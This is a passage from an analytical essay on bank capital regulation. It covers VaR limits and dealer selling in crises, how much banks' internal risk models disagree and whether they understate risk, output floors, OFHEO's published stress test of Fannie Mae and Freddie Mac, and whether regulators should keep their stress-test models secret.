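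But a loss of funding could produce the same pattern. Lenders to an investment bank also watch volatility, and when it rises they ask for more collateral or refuse to lend. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both lost access to short-term loans in 2008, and no change to their risk models would have replaced that money. The two causes are hard to separate even in principle under Adrian and Shin's own theory, because it assumes that a bank's creditors impose the VaR limit.

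Banks' VaR models did not react especially quickly. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk before, during and after the financial crisis*, compared the VaR figures of several large American banks with benchmarks estimated directly from the same banks' trading revenues. The banks' figures were too high before and after the crisis. During it, losses exceeded VaR too often, and did so in clusters. Clustering means that a model fails to adjust after a bad day, since losses would otherwise be no more likely to exceed VaR the next day than on any other.

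An earlier version of the study, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (2014), found that GARCH models did best in the crisis. These models estimate tomorrow's volatility from recent price changes and volatility, so they respond quickly to turbulence. The GARCH benchmarks had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and their exceptions did not cluster.

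If VaR limits force banks to sell, the banks' poor models may have delayed some sales, because a bank whose VaR responds late takes longer to reach its limit. Better models would have given banks earlier warning but also triggered sales sooner. A supervisor who pushes every bank toward the most accurate model may therefore get better backtests but more abrupt selling. The studies of VaR accuracy cannot show whether that would have happened, because they have no data on what the banks sold.

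### March 2020 and the relief on multipliers

When the COVID-19 pandemic reached Europe and America in March 2020, banks' clients were the first to sell US government bonds, or Treasuries. Foreign central banks and mutual funds wanted cash and sold the assets that were easiest to sell. Dealers, many of which belong to large banks, normally buy at such times and resell later. Li and colleagues report that this time dealers reduced their own holdings of Treasuries while prices were falling.

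In early 2020, the risk models of large American banks failed many times in the same weeks. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the most important American banks had 57 backtesting exceptions between them in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each. An accurate model would produce fewer than one a quarter. Losses on the positions involved came to $6.3 billion, and credit and interest rates contributed most.

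To test whether the banks had made the same modelling mistake, Abboud and colleagues ran six versions of VaR on a simple portfolio of equal parts American shares, Treasuries and corporate bonds. Some versions used the past year's unadjusted price changes, while others were GARCH models, with new data arriving promptly or late. The best versions had six exceptions in the quarter and the worst had eleven. Models of quite different design failed together because the market had moved so far. The S&P 500 fell 12 percent in one day, twice as much as on a 1-in-100 day during 2007–09. Even if banks had used more varied models, they would still have had many exceptions in the same month.

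Under the backtesting rule, those exceptions would have raised the banks' capital requirements. A bank with no earlier exceptions would see its multiplier go from 3 to 3.5 after six of them and to 3.65 after seven. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic stopped this from happening:

| Regulator | Relief in 2020 |
|---|---|
| United States | Banks could keep their end-2019 multiplier until 30 September. Regulators later disregarded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. |
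| United Kingdom | From 30 March, banks could offset a higher multiplier by reducing the capital they needed for risks that VaR leaves out. The relief ended on 30 September. |
| Euro area | From 16 April, the supervisor lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets by judgement, to offset the part that rises with exceptions. |

Abboud and colleagues estimate the effect in the United States at about $3.3 billion, or 9 percent of the market-risk capital that banks would otherwise have needed. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority wanted to avoid capital requirements that rise in a downturn, according to its *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020). The European Central Bank (2020) wanted banks to keep making markets, which means standing ready to buy from and sell to clients.

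The relief shows what supervisors feared, but it is not evidence that the multiplier had made any bank sell. A new multiplier applies only after the quarterly count of exceptions, so it could have influenced trading in mid-March only if banks anticipated it. Two other pressures remained despite the relief. VaR itself still rose with volatility, which raised the capital charge, and the relief did not apply to the limits banks set for their own trading desks.

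The banks did not withdraw from trading in general, either. Abboud and colleagues found that the largest ones made money on trading overall in March, because gains on new positions more than covered losses on old ones. They traded more than usual, whereas in 2008 trading had dried up. A dealer can trade more while holding less if it sells what it buys within hours instead of days.

### Trading desks near their limits

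Since 2020, researchers have been able to use confidential reports that large American banks file under the Volcker Rule, a law that restricts banks' trading on their own account. The reports give each trading desk's daily VaR, limit and positions, so researchers can make the comparison that is missing from the Japanese episode.

Li and colleagues followed 18 Treasury desks at ten large banks from January 2015 to March 2023. The average desk had a VaR of $4.2 million against a limit of $12.2 million and used about 30 percent of its limit. In March 2020 average usage came close to 100 percent. Banks could have raised the limits, and some did, but not by enough. Even that month, a desk's limit had only a 3 percent chance of rising on a given day.

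When a desk's limit usage doubled, its net position changed by about 10 percent less over the following week, on average. During the COVID-19 crisis, desks whose usage doubled also bought about 15 percent less from clients. Desks closer to their limits sold more to the Federal Reserve, which had begun emergency purchases, and offered their bonds at slightly lower prices. They discounted long-term bonds the most, which add more to VaR than short-term ones.

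These details help to separate the effect of a VaR limit from that of other constraints. Large American banks also face the supplementary leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure that ignores how risky the exposure is. Desks' net positions responded more than their gross positions. Pressure from the leverage ratio would have led desks to cut gross positions and given them no special reason to shed long-term bonds. The ratio also uses averages over a whole quarter, so a few days of heavy buying hardly affect it. Li and colleagues nevertheless found signs that pressure on the leverage ratio played some part when companies drew heavily on their credit lines, which enlarged the banks' balance sheets.

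A bank may lower a desk's limit because it expects trouble in the market, and that trouble may itself reduce trading, so a simple comparison of desks could still mislead. Bräuning and Stein (2024), in *The Effect of Primary Dealer Constraints on Intermediation in the Treasury Market*, address this by isolating changes in one dealer's limits that other dealers did not share. Because a few dealers handle most of the trading, even a change at one dealer can move the whole market. A tightening of one standard deviation reduced dealers' net positions by 2.1 percent and their turnover by 1.7 percent, and widened the gap between buying and selling prices by 2.4 percent. The effect came entirely from notes and bonds. Treasury bills were unaffected, as one would expect from a limit on risk, because their prices barely move.

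Bräuning and Stein found a smaller, statistically insignificant effect when they used raw changes in limits, so the larger effect depends on how they isolated the shocks. They also found that the leverage ratio mattered more than Li and colleagues' daily and weekly data suggest. When a bank's ratio fell by one percentage point relative to other banks, its dealer's gross Treasury position fell by about 9 percentage points. Dealers would therefore still face pressure to cut positions if a limit that ignores risk replaced VaR, but they would cut different securities.

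*Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making* (2022) provides similar evidence from the corporate bond market, covering dealers from 2017 to 2020. Their risk limits also came closer to binding in March 2020, although the dealers had eased them.

All this research concerns limits that banks set for themselves, using their own models. Regulations require market-making desks to have such limits and the models to meet minimum standards, and supervisors review both. But the banks choose the size of the limits, and large hedge funds commonly use similar ones. Dealers also failed to absorb a wave of Treasury sales when war broke out in Europe in September 1939, decades before anyone calculated VaR, and the Federal Reserve had to buy, as it did in 2020.

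On 13 March 2020, just before the emergency purchases began, the desks were using between 15 and 108 percent of their VaR limits. Some could have bought more, and Li and colleagues could detect the effect of the limits only because the desks differed in this way. Once the Federal Reserve was buying, dealers that sold more to it also bought more from their clients. Their sales moved risk to a buyer that had no VaR limit, which interrupted the cycle of falling prices and further sales.

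### How strongly each episode supports the claim

The table has separate grades for two claims. The first is that VaR limits made firms sell or stop buying. The second is that firms did so together because regulators had led them to use the same risk model.

| Episode | Who sold | VaR limits caused sales | A common regulatory model caused sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1998 | LTCM; banks' sales are not well documented | Weak support | No support |
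| Japan, 2003 | Japanese banks, dealers, foreign investors | Moderate support | Weak support |
| August 2007 | Statistical hedge funds | No support | No support |
| 2007–09 | Large dealers and investment banks | Weak to moderate support | Weak support |
| March 2020 | Clients first, then dealers | Strong support for dealers | No support |

The evidence is strongest for March 2020, because researchers could compare desks with different amounts of room under their limits on the same day. The Japanese episode may have been a purer case of forced selling, since no central bank or pandemic complicates it as much, but the evidence for it is mostly the timing and who was buying and who was selling. The selling in 2007–09 is beyond doubt, but limits, lenders or both could have caused it.

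The grades in the last column are low partly because nobody has compared banks with similar holdings and similar limits but different models, some following a regulator's method closely and others not. The closest substitute is Abboud and colleagues' exercise with six models, in which the choice of model made only a moderate difference to the number of exceptions. A regulator worried about simultaneous selling has better evidence for monitoring how close banks are to their limits, and who could buy if they had to sell, than for making their models differ.

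## Did letting banks build their own models keep those models different?

Large banks that built their own models produced quite different figures for the same positions. Supervisors found this by repeatedly giving banks identical hypothetical portfolios and comparing the results. Some of the variation reflected reasonable disagreement about data and method. Some of it also lowered banks' capital requirements, especially at banks that were short of capital.

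### Identical portfolios, different answers

The Basel Committee published the results of three such exercises in 2013, all under the title *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*. The first, published in January, covered the trading models of 15 banks. For the second, published in December, 17 banks in nine jurisdictions ran their approved models for two weeks in June on 35 portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit. Supervisors then visited six of the banks to find out why their results differed.

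One of the 35 portfolios combined all the others. The capital it required ranged from €6.3 million at one bank to €19.7 million at another. The average was €14.3 million, and the standard deviation was 26 percent of that.

Supervisors caused part of the variation in the first exercise, because they can set a bank's multiplier above the minimum of 3. Multipliers went as high as 5.5, and setting them all to 3 cut the standard deviation from 31 to 23 percent of the average. In the second exercise, the highest VaR multiplier was 4.2. Setting every multiplier to 3 left the range for the combined portfolio unchanged and raised the standard deviation from 26 to 30 percent. Supervisors had apparently given higher multipliers to some banks whose models produced low figures, which brought their results closer to the other banks'. Almost all the variation in the second exercise therefore came from the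 banks' modelling choices.

The length of the data history mattered a great deal, as did the way banks combined general market risk with the risk of individual issuers. It made no clear difference whether a bank replayed past price changes or simulated random ones. The Basel Committee recalculated every bank's VaR using the same data period, percentile method and treatment of the ten-day horizon. This reduced the variation by only about a third, so a regulator who fixed these choices would have left most of it in place. The rest came from the banks' calculations of what the portfolios would have gained or lost on each past day, which depend on how a bank prices its positions and which risks it includes.

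Banks also disagreed about how much the risks in a mixed portfolio offset one another. The VaR of the combined portfolio was 60 percent lower than the sum of the VaRs of its parts at one bank and 87 percent lower at another. If the VaRs of the parts added up to €100 million, the first bank would report €40 million and the second €13 million.

In 1996 the Committee treated such disagreement as a defect. By 2013 it wanted some diversity in modelling, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk the same way. It also thought too much variation would undermine confidence in capital ratios. It did not say how much variation was acceptable, or which banks' models were right.

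Loans matter more than trading for most banks' capital. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates each borrower's probability of default and, in the advanced version, the share of the loan it would lose in a default. In the exercise that the Basel Committee (2013) published in July, 32 banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky the borrowers were. If each bank had started with a capital ratio of 10 percent and replaced its own risk weights with the median bank's, the ratio would have moved by less than one percentage point at 22 of the 32 banks and by up to two points at the extremes.

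In a wider comparison of more than 100 banks, up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights for credit came from differences in what the banks owned. A bank that holds mostly safe mortgages should have a lower average than one that lends to small companies, so comparing published risk weights greatly exaggerates the disagreement between models.

### European models since 2013

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that co-ordinates bank supervision, runs a similar exercise every year. EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks, which is every EU banking group with an approved internal model for market risk. The agency measures dispersion as

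(Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1),

where a quarter of the banks report less than Q1 and a quarter report more than Q3. The last column of the table converts this into the gap between a fairly low bank and a fairly high one.

| Measure | Average dispersion, 2025 | Q3 when Q1 is €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main part of the common formula | 8% | €117 |
| VaR | 14% | €133 |
| Stressed VaR, based on a past crisis | 27% | €174 |
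| Incremental risk charge, for defaults and downgrades | 43% | €251 |

Banks agree fairly well about ordinary trading losses, for which they have plenty of data, but much less about crises and defaults. Their results still differ somewhat even under the common formula, because each bank has to work out how its positions respond to price changes.

VaR dispersion was 27 percent in the 2021 exercise and 14 percent in both 2024 and 2025. The EBA attributes the high 2021 figure to pandemic market turmoil, which magnified the differences between models, and part of the later decline to clearer instructions and a stable set of portfolios. The decline therefore does not necessarily mean that the models have become more alike.

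The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) shows that banks' estimates of default probability converged between 2015 and 2024 for some types of loan, while their estimates of the loss after a default showed no clear trend. During these years the EBA was trying to make banks' methods more uniform because it considered some of the variation unjustified.

### Telling leniency from honest disagreement

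Suppose that each bank in a group needs €100 million of capital, and that honest mistakes spread their estimates evenly between €80 million and €120 million. The mistakes cancel out, so the group has enough capital overall. If every bank then cuts its estimate by €15 million, the estimates run from €65 million to €105 million. The range is still €40 million, but the group is now 15 percent short. The benchmarking exercises mainly measure how far apart the banks' estimates are, so they could fail to detect the shortfall at all.

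Researchers have therefore looked for a connection between a bank's risk estimates and its need for a lower capital requirement. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), studied how often banks' trading losses exceeded the VaR they had reported. Banks had substantially more of these exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain, and at banks with large trading operations.

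Even if banks were not deliberately understating risk, a model that reacts slowly would also fail more often in a crisis, when banks are losing capital. Begley and colleagues addressed this by using the backtesting rules, under which the benefit of reporting a low VaR changes abruptly at a certain number of past exceptions. Banks' behaviour also changed at that number, which is hard to explain by slow models alone. But banks probably did not always understate their risk, since O'Brien and Szerszeń found that American banks' VaR figures were too high before and after the 2007–09 crisis.

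Loans that several banks make together allow a more direct test, because each bank estimates the risk of the same borrower. Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared these estimates in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the same bank's estimates became more favourable when its capital was low. Across a portfolio, the difference in average default probability was as large as one percentage point. A difference that large could raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9 to 12 percent. Poorly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that the estimates were less informative as well as more optimistic.

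In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche followed 115 banks from 21 OECD countries that eventually received approval to use internal models for credit risk. After approval, risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets. The fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since banks with safe loans have the most to gain from a model that rates those loans as safe, and the rules were meant to reward such banks. But the fall was largest at weakly capitalised banks, and in countries where the legal framework for supervision was weak or each supervisor oversaw many banks using internal models, a pattern that safer lending would not obviously produce.

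The German evidence is the most damaging to the banks because it shows how the loans performed. When Germany introduced model-based requirements in 2007, banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig could compare loans under the two systems. Their paper, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), concludes that banks systematically under-reported risk, especially where they gained most by doing so. According to a 2016 version, default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models predicted. Loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on them, so the loan officers, at least, seem to have known that these borrowers were riskier than the models implied.

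Banks could also reduce their capital requirements without changing their models. Assets held for trading had different rules from other assets, and a bank's stated intention to trade an asset largely decided which rules applied. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* calls this criterion subjective and difficult to police.

More recent European data are more favorable to the banks. Since 2024, supervisors have collected the default probabilities that banks estimate for their accounts as well as those they use for capital requirements. If banks were still understating only the regulatory estimates, we would expect those to be lower than the accounting ones, but they are usually higher. For loans to companies under the advanced approach, the median bank's accounting figure is 81 percent of its regulatory one, and for residential mortgages it is 63 percent. The EBA points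 out that regulatory estimates include minimum values and a margin for error, so the comparison does not show that the underlying models are unbiased. It does suggest that these additions now offset at least some of any optimism that remains in the models.

National supervisors also reviewed 39 of the banks in the latest market-risk exercise. Fourteen had results that were too low or too high compared with the benchmarks, and the supervisors accepted the explanation for twelve of them. Only one underestimate remained unexplained. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can do well on standard portfolios and still understate the risk of the bank's actual portfolio.

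### Why supervisors cannot simply reject lenient models

Jean-Edouard Colliard's *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019) offers a theory of the problem. In the theory, a bank knows more than its supervisor about which models describe its assets well. Several models may look plausible, and the bank can submit the one that gives the lowest capital requirement. The supervisor can audit the model, but audits are costly.

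Some invented numbers show how the incentives work. Suppose an accurate model would require €100 million of capital and a lenient one €70 million. If a euro of capital costs the bank 5 cents a year more than a euro of debt, the lenient model saves it €1.5 million a year. If the penalty for getting caught is €10 million, the supervisor would have to catch a lenient model at least 15 percent of the time to make it unprofitable. If the rules let the lenient model reduce required capital by only half as much, the bank would save €0.75 million a year, and catching it 7.5 percent of the time would be enough.

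Colliard concludes that a supervisor should make capital requirements respond less to measured risk than would be ideal if banks modeled their risk honestly. This reduces the need for audits, but safe banks must then hold more capital than their risk warrants, or risky banks less. In his theory, a national supervisor might also knowingly tolerate biased models because it may prefer lower capital requirements than an international authority would set. The remedies he discusses include heavier reliance on backtesting and a leverage ratio, which does not depend on risk models.

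### Fewer models and a floor under the rest

The Basel Committee took some steps in this direction. After the 2013 exercises, it proposed to fix more of the parameters in trading models, limit how much banks could offset risks, and stop banks from modelling certain complex credit products. A package agreed in 2017 restricted internal models further and added an output floor. According to *The EU banking package*, a guide from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, the purpose was to reduce unwarranted differences between banks' risk-weighted assets.

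Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 percent of what the standardised approaches would give. If a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standardised approaches and $60 billion under its own models, the floor raises the second figure to $72.5 billion. If the bank needs capital worth 10 percent of risk-weighted assets, its requirement rises from $6 billion to $7.25 billion.

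This bank gains nothing from making its models even more lenient. But a bank whose honest figure is $90 billion could still understate it as $72.5 billion and save $1.75 billion of capital. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from gaming its model, but banks above the floor have the same incentive to do so as before. The floor also makes banks more alike, because the standardised formula alone determines how much capital another loan requires for every bank at the floor.

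A floor works only if it does not depend on the banks' own models. In the December 2013 exercise, the rules set a floor under the modelled charge for some complex credit products, but banks calculated that floor partly from their own estimates of default and loss. The floor calculation varied more between banks than any of the models did.

The original timetable, which EBA used to estimate the reform's effects, started the floor at 50 percent in 2022 and raised it to 72.5 percent in January 2027. Regulators later postponed it. In the EU the floor began at 50 percent in 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030. Banks also disputed how widely it should apply. Gleiss Lutz's *Memorandum Transposition of output floor in EU law* (2021), a law firm's paper linked to the European Banking Federation, argued that the EU could apply the floor as a separate test covering only the Basel minimum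 requirements, and not the additional requirements that European authorities impose. EU lawmakers did not adopt this approach.

### Internal models in 2026

The United States, the EU and the UK are moving in different directions. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve's board considered proposals under which the largest American banks would calculate their risk-weighted assets one way instead of the two that existing rules require. The proposals leave out the output floor for market risk and use the standardised result as a cap instead. Governor Michael S. Barr voted against them (*Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, 2026).

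A floor is very different from a cap. The table is for a hypothetical bank whose only risk is trading and whose standardised requirement is $100 million.

| Requirement from the bank's own model | With a floor at 72.5% | With a cap at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $72.5 million | $60 million |
| $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| $110 million | $110 million | $100 million |

Under the cap, a model can lower the bank's capital requirement but never raise it above the standardised figure, so a model that detects a risk the formula misses would not make the bank hold more capital. A floor addresses the more likely error, because there is evidence that banks tend to err towards low figures when capital is short. Supporters of the cap could still argue that it protects banks from models that overreact, and that supervisors would have to approve the models anyway.

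Barr also defended the existing double calculation, arguing that the two approaches assess risk differently and that each can help show whether a bank has enough capital. Using both keeps some of the benefit of diverse models without relying on banks to differ from one another. He estimated that the March proposals, together with planned changes to the stress tests, would reduce the largest banks' common equity requirements by 4.8 percent, and he feared that other countries would copy the decision to leave out the floor.

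Most EU banks that use internal models for trading are expected to give them up for the standardised approach when the new market-risk rules take effect, so the EBA is not collecting data on these models in 2026. But one national supervisor gave a bank's VaR models high priority because the supervisor will still use them in its own review of the bank after the change. For credit risk, internal models now cover slightly less than half of performing exposures. They cover 57.6 percent at the largest institutions and 13.3 percent at smaller ones.

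The UK is trying to keep internal models available to banks. In an April 2026 speech, the Bank of England said that most of its version of the Basel rules would start in January 2027, including a more risk-sensitive standardised approach to trading. It plans to introduce the new internal-models rules for trading a year later, after considering what the United States and the EU do. Banks will have to show for each trading desk that their model captures the desk's risks. For credit risk, the Bank wants to make it easier for medium-sized firms to use models. Some of these firms lack the historical data to do so, which weakens competition with the largest banks.

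### What a common formula gets wrong

Banks argue, with some justification, that common formulas measure risk poorly. A formula might give two mortgages the same risk weight because the loans and houses are worth the same, even though only one borrower has a secure job. The riskier loan earns more interest and requires no more capital, so every bank under the formula has a reason to prefer it. Banks can therefore still game the rules, through their choice of assets instead of models. This may also make their holdings more alike, and similar holdings contribute more to simultaneous selling than similar models do.

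Uniform rules can also suit large markets better than small ones. Under the new trading rules, a bank may model a particular risk only if it can show enough actual market prices for that risk. The Australian Banking Association's *BCBS CD Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) objected that the proposed test would penalise smaller markets. In Australia, trading is regularly thin in December and January, so prices can be temporarily scarce even in a reasonably liquid market.

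The 2013 exercise on loans is the best evidence for letting banks use their own models. The models agreed closely on which borrowers were riskier, so a formula that ignores them throws away useful information. But they disagreed about the level of risk, and lenient estimates could go unnoticed within that disagreement. European mortgages show how hard it is to tell leniency from real knowledge of borrowers. Until 2025, the rules set a minimum average loss of 10 percent on mortgages that default, and many banks would otherwise have used a lower figure. The minimum may have ignored what these banks knew about their borrowers, or it may have stopped them from being too optimistic, and their preference for a lower figure doesn't show which.

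Internal models therefore gave the banking system real variety, but not all of it was useful. Diversity protects a system best when banks' mistakes are unrelated, and banks short of capital tend to make the same mistake at the same time. A common formula prevents this, but it also removes the useful disagreement.

Regulators can let banks make some of the estimates and set the rest themselves. Under the foundation version of the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the probability of default, and the regulator sets most of the assumptions about losses after a default. This still uses the bank's knowledge of its borrowers, but the regulator sets the estimate with the least data behind it. For loans to companies, the standard deviation of banks' average loss figures is 14 percent of the mean under the foundation version and 32 percent under the advanced version. Use of the foundation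 version in the EU rose markedly in 2025, when the new rules took effect. But if the regulator's loss figures are too low, all the banks using them will be short of capital in the same recession.

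## What is gained and lost when a regulator's test is known in advance?

A regulator that sets its own loss figures can publish them, so that firms know how it will measure their losses before they decide what to buy. The United States tried this with two very large mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both firms reported more capital than the published test required in each of the 24 quarters it was in force. The last of those quarters ended on 30 June 2008, and ten weeks later the government took control of both firms, judging them insolvent. The rescue eventually cost the US Treasury $187.5 billion.

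### A test that anyone could reproduce

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for a fee, and in mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two firms and required it to base one of their capital requirements on a stress test. Each firm needed enough capital to survive ten years of bad interest rates and mortgage losses, plus 30 percent of that amount for management and operations risk.

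The law set much of the test's content, including formulas for the interest-rate scenarios, and required OFHEO to relate mortgage losses to the worst regional experience it could find. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The law also required public consultation and a description specific enough that anyone with the data could apply the test. "The model can't be a black box," OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999. The agency printed every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It made its first proposal in 1996 and issued the final rule in 2001, and the test took effect in 2002.

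The model was public, so Frame, Gerardi and Willen could rebuild its main component in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). This component covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the two firms' business. It estimated the chance of default from the loan's age, its size relative to the price of the house, whether the owner was an investor, and the probability that the debt now exceeded the house's value. OFHEO fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it.

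Borrowers' behaviour changed in the meantime. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90 percent of the house price was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60 percent, but in data from 2001 to 2008 it was sixteen times as likely. At the end of 2007, about 2 percent of the firms' loans were defaulting within two years, while OFHEO's model predicted about 0.5 percent. Over the whole crisis, defaults were four to five times the prediction. Frame and colleagues ran the model on actual house prices and interest rates, so the error came from the model and not from a mild scenario.

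They then ran OFHEO's ten-year stress test with three versions of the model. The law set a separate minimum of 0.45 percent for capital against guaranteed loans, so a projected loss above that figure would have meant the minimum was too low.

| Version of the model | First projected loss | Loss exceeds 0.45% of loans | Projected loss at the time of the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | Early 2008 | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
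| Re-estimated every quarter | Early 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | End of 2006 | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

Re-estimating the model would have given OFHEO about nine months' more warning. The test was also too easy because its scenario had house prices rise 2 percent over the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default, and then fall 11 percent from their peak. A house bought for $100,000 with a $90,000 loan would have been worth about $91,000 at the bottom, slightly more than the debt. In the actual bust, prices fell 18 percent, which would have left the house worth $82,000. With the actual path of prices and the best version of the model, the projected loss reached 0.67 percent in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue.

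Nobody could have put that price path into a test in 2006, and most investors and credit rating agencies did not expect a national fall of this size either. Frame and colleagues are more critical of the assumption that prices would rise at first. They also point out that the test covered only loans the firms already had, a problem that better data would not have solved. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved test implied that the firms could have survived the same bust two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. OFHEO had considered including future loans, but in 2002 Congress's auditors advised against it because any assumption about them would be speculative.

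### Did publication do the harm?

Publication could have done harm by showing the firms which risks the model missed. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), an earlier version of the study, states that the firms were able to take on such risks because OFHEO had published its model, and gives loans to borrowers with weak credit histories as an example. Neither version tests this claim, and the data in the 2015 version give it limited support. The tenth-percentile credit score among borrowers fell only from 650 to 625 between 1999 and 2007. Loans with little proof of income were about 10 percent of the firms' holdings in early 2005, and their share grew modestly after that. When Frame and colleagues added credit scores and documentation to the model, its forecasts hardly improved. Adding local unemployment and more detailed house prices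 helped much more, but a firm can't easily exploit the omission of those variables by choosing weaker borrowers.

The firms also had little to gain from gaming the test, because the legal minimum for capital was stricter. From 2003 to 2007, the capital that the test required of Freddie Mac was less than 2 percent of its assets, while the legal minimum was between 3 and 4.5 percent. Buying a riskier mortgage therefore did not raise the total capital Freddie Mac needed, whether or not the model recognised the risk. The firms might have cared about the test if its requirement had approached the legal minimum, and publication would have let them see this coming. But the legal minimum ignored differences in risk, so it would have given them a reason to buy riskier loans even if OFHEO had kept its model secret.

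The legal difficulty of changing the rule better explains why the parameters were old. OFHEO had spent almost a decade writing the rule, and any material change to the model meant repeating much of that procedure. Changes were still legally possible, and OFHEO issued technical amendments in December 2006. It could perhaps also have written a rule requiring it to re-estimate the model every year by a published method, and anyone with the data could have reproduced the results just as well.

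OFHEO also had political reasons to leave the test unchanged. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. When OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, an initial version of its 2005 budget made the money conditional on replacing its director. A regulator in this position would hesitate to raise the firms' capital requirements, whatever procedure it followed.

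In 2013 Frame and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why OFHEO had failed to update the model. By 2015 they believed that the disclosure requirements, the legal limits on the scenarios and the firms' political power had all contributed. These causes probably reinforced one another. If a regulator must publish each change before making it, firms can calculate what the change will cost them and lobby against it. But a politically secure regulator can revise its model every year even if the model is public, and a weak one may fail to update a model that is secret. So the case is stronger evidence against making a model hard to change than against publishing it.

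### Cheap insurance against the test

In a 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr describes how some large American banks improved their stress-test results without seeing the regulator's full models. In the late 2010s these banks bought "macro hedges", many of which were contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were short-term, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. Barr says they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

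Suppose a bank pays $10 million for a three-month contract that will pay $2 billion if share prices fall by 40 percent. The stress scenario includes such a fall, so the hedge reduces the bank's projected loss by $2 billion. At that time the Federal Reserve could stop a bank from paying shareholders if its projected capital was too low, so the hedge may let the bank pay out $2 billion more. If a dollar of capital costs the bank 5 cents a year more than a dollar of debt, replacing that $2 billion with debt saves $100 million a year. Renewing the hedge every three months costs $40 million a year.

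Now suppose a real recession begins and share prices fall by 20 percent in the first three months. The contract expires without paying anything. Investors now think a further fall is quite possible, so a new contract might cost $300 million instead of $10 million. If the bank can't afford to keep renewing the contract, it goes through the rest of the recession with $2 billion less capital and no hedge, although its test result assumed it would have one.

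Such a hedge would pay out if a sudden crash came before it expired. It is still a form of gaming, because the bank substitutes three months of insurance for capital that it would have throughout a long recession.

Barr uses the episode to argue against fully disclosing the Federal Reserve's models and scenarios, because banks that knew more could also adjust their loans and securities to exploit the models' weak points. But the banks bought these hedges when the models were still partly secret. They only needed to know that the scenario would be a severe recession, which was easy to predict. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by examining what the banks were doing, which they would need to do whether or not the Fed disclosed everything. Barr does not name the banks or say how much capital they avoided, so his account shows that the gaming happened but not how much it weakened them.

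### When a secret model is better

Secrecy can also do harm, because a bank that can't predict the test may avoid investments that would benefit society. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) weighs this harm against that of gaming. In its theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a model's imperfect estimate. The safe asset always passes the test, and the risky one passes if the estimate is above a pass mark that the bank knows. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and bears a cost c, for instance because its share price falls.

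In one version, the safe asset always pays $1. The risky asset pays $2 in normal times and ω in a crisis, where ω is between zero and $1. If p is the probability of a crisis, the bank's expected gain from choosing the risky asset is

u = 2(1 − p) + pω − 1.

A crisis also leaves a bank that holds the risky asset short of cash, which costs society an additional L. Society's expected gain is therefore

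v = u − pL.

If p is one half and L is 50 cents, the bank gains ω/2, so it always wants the risky asset. Society gains ω/2 minus 25 cents, which is positive only if the asset would be worth more than 50 cents in a crisis.

If the regulator publishes its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows that the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider the chance q that the asset will pass, and it invests only if

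q × u ≥ (1 − q) × c.

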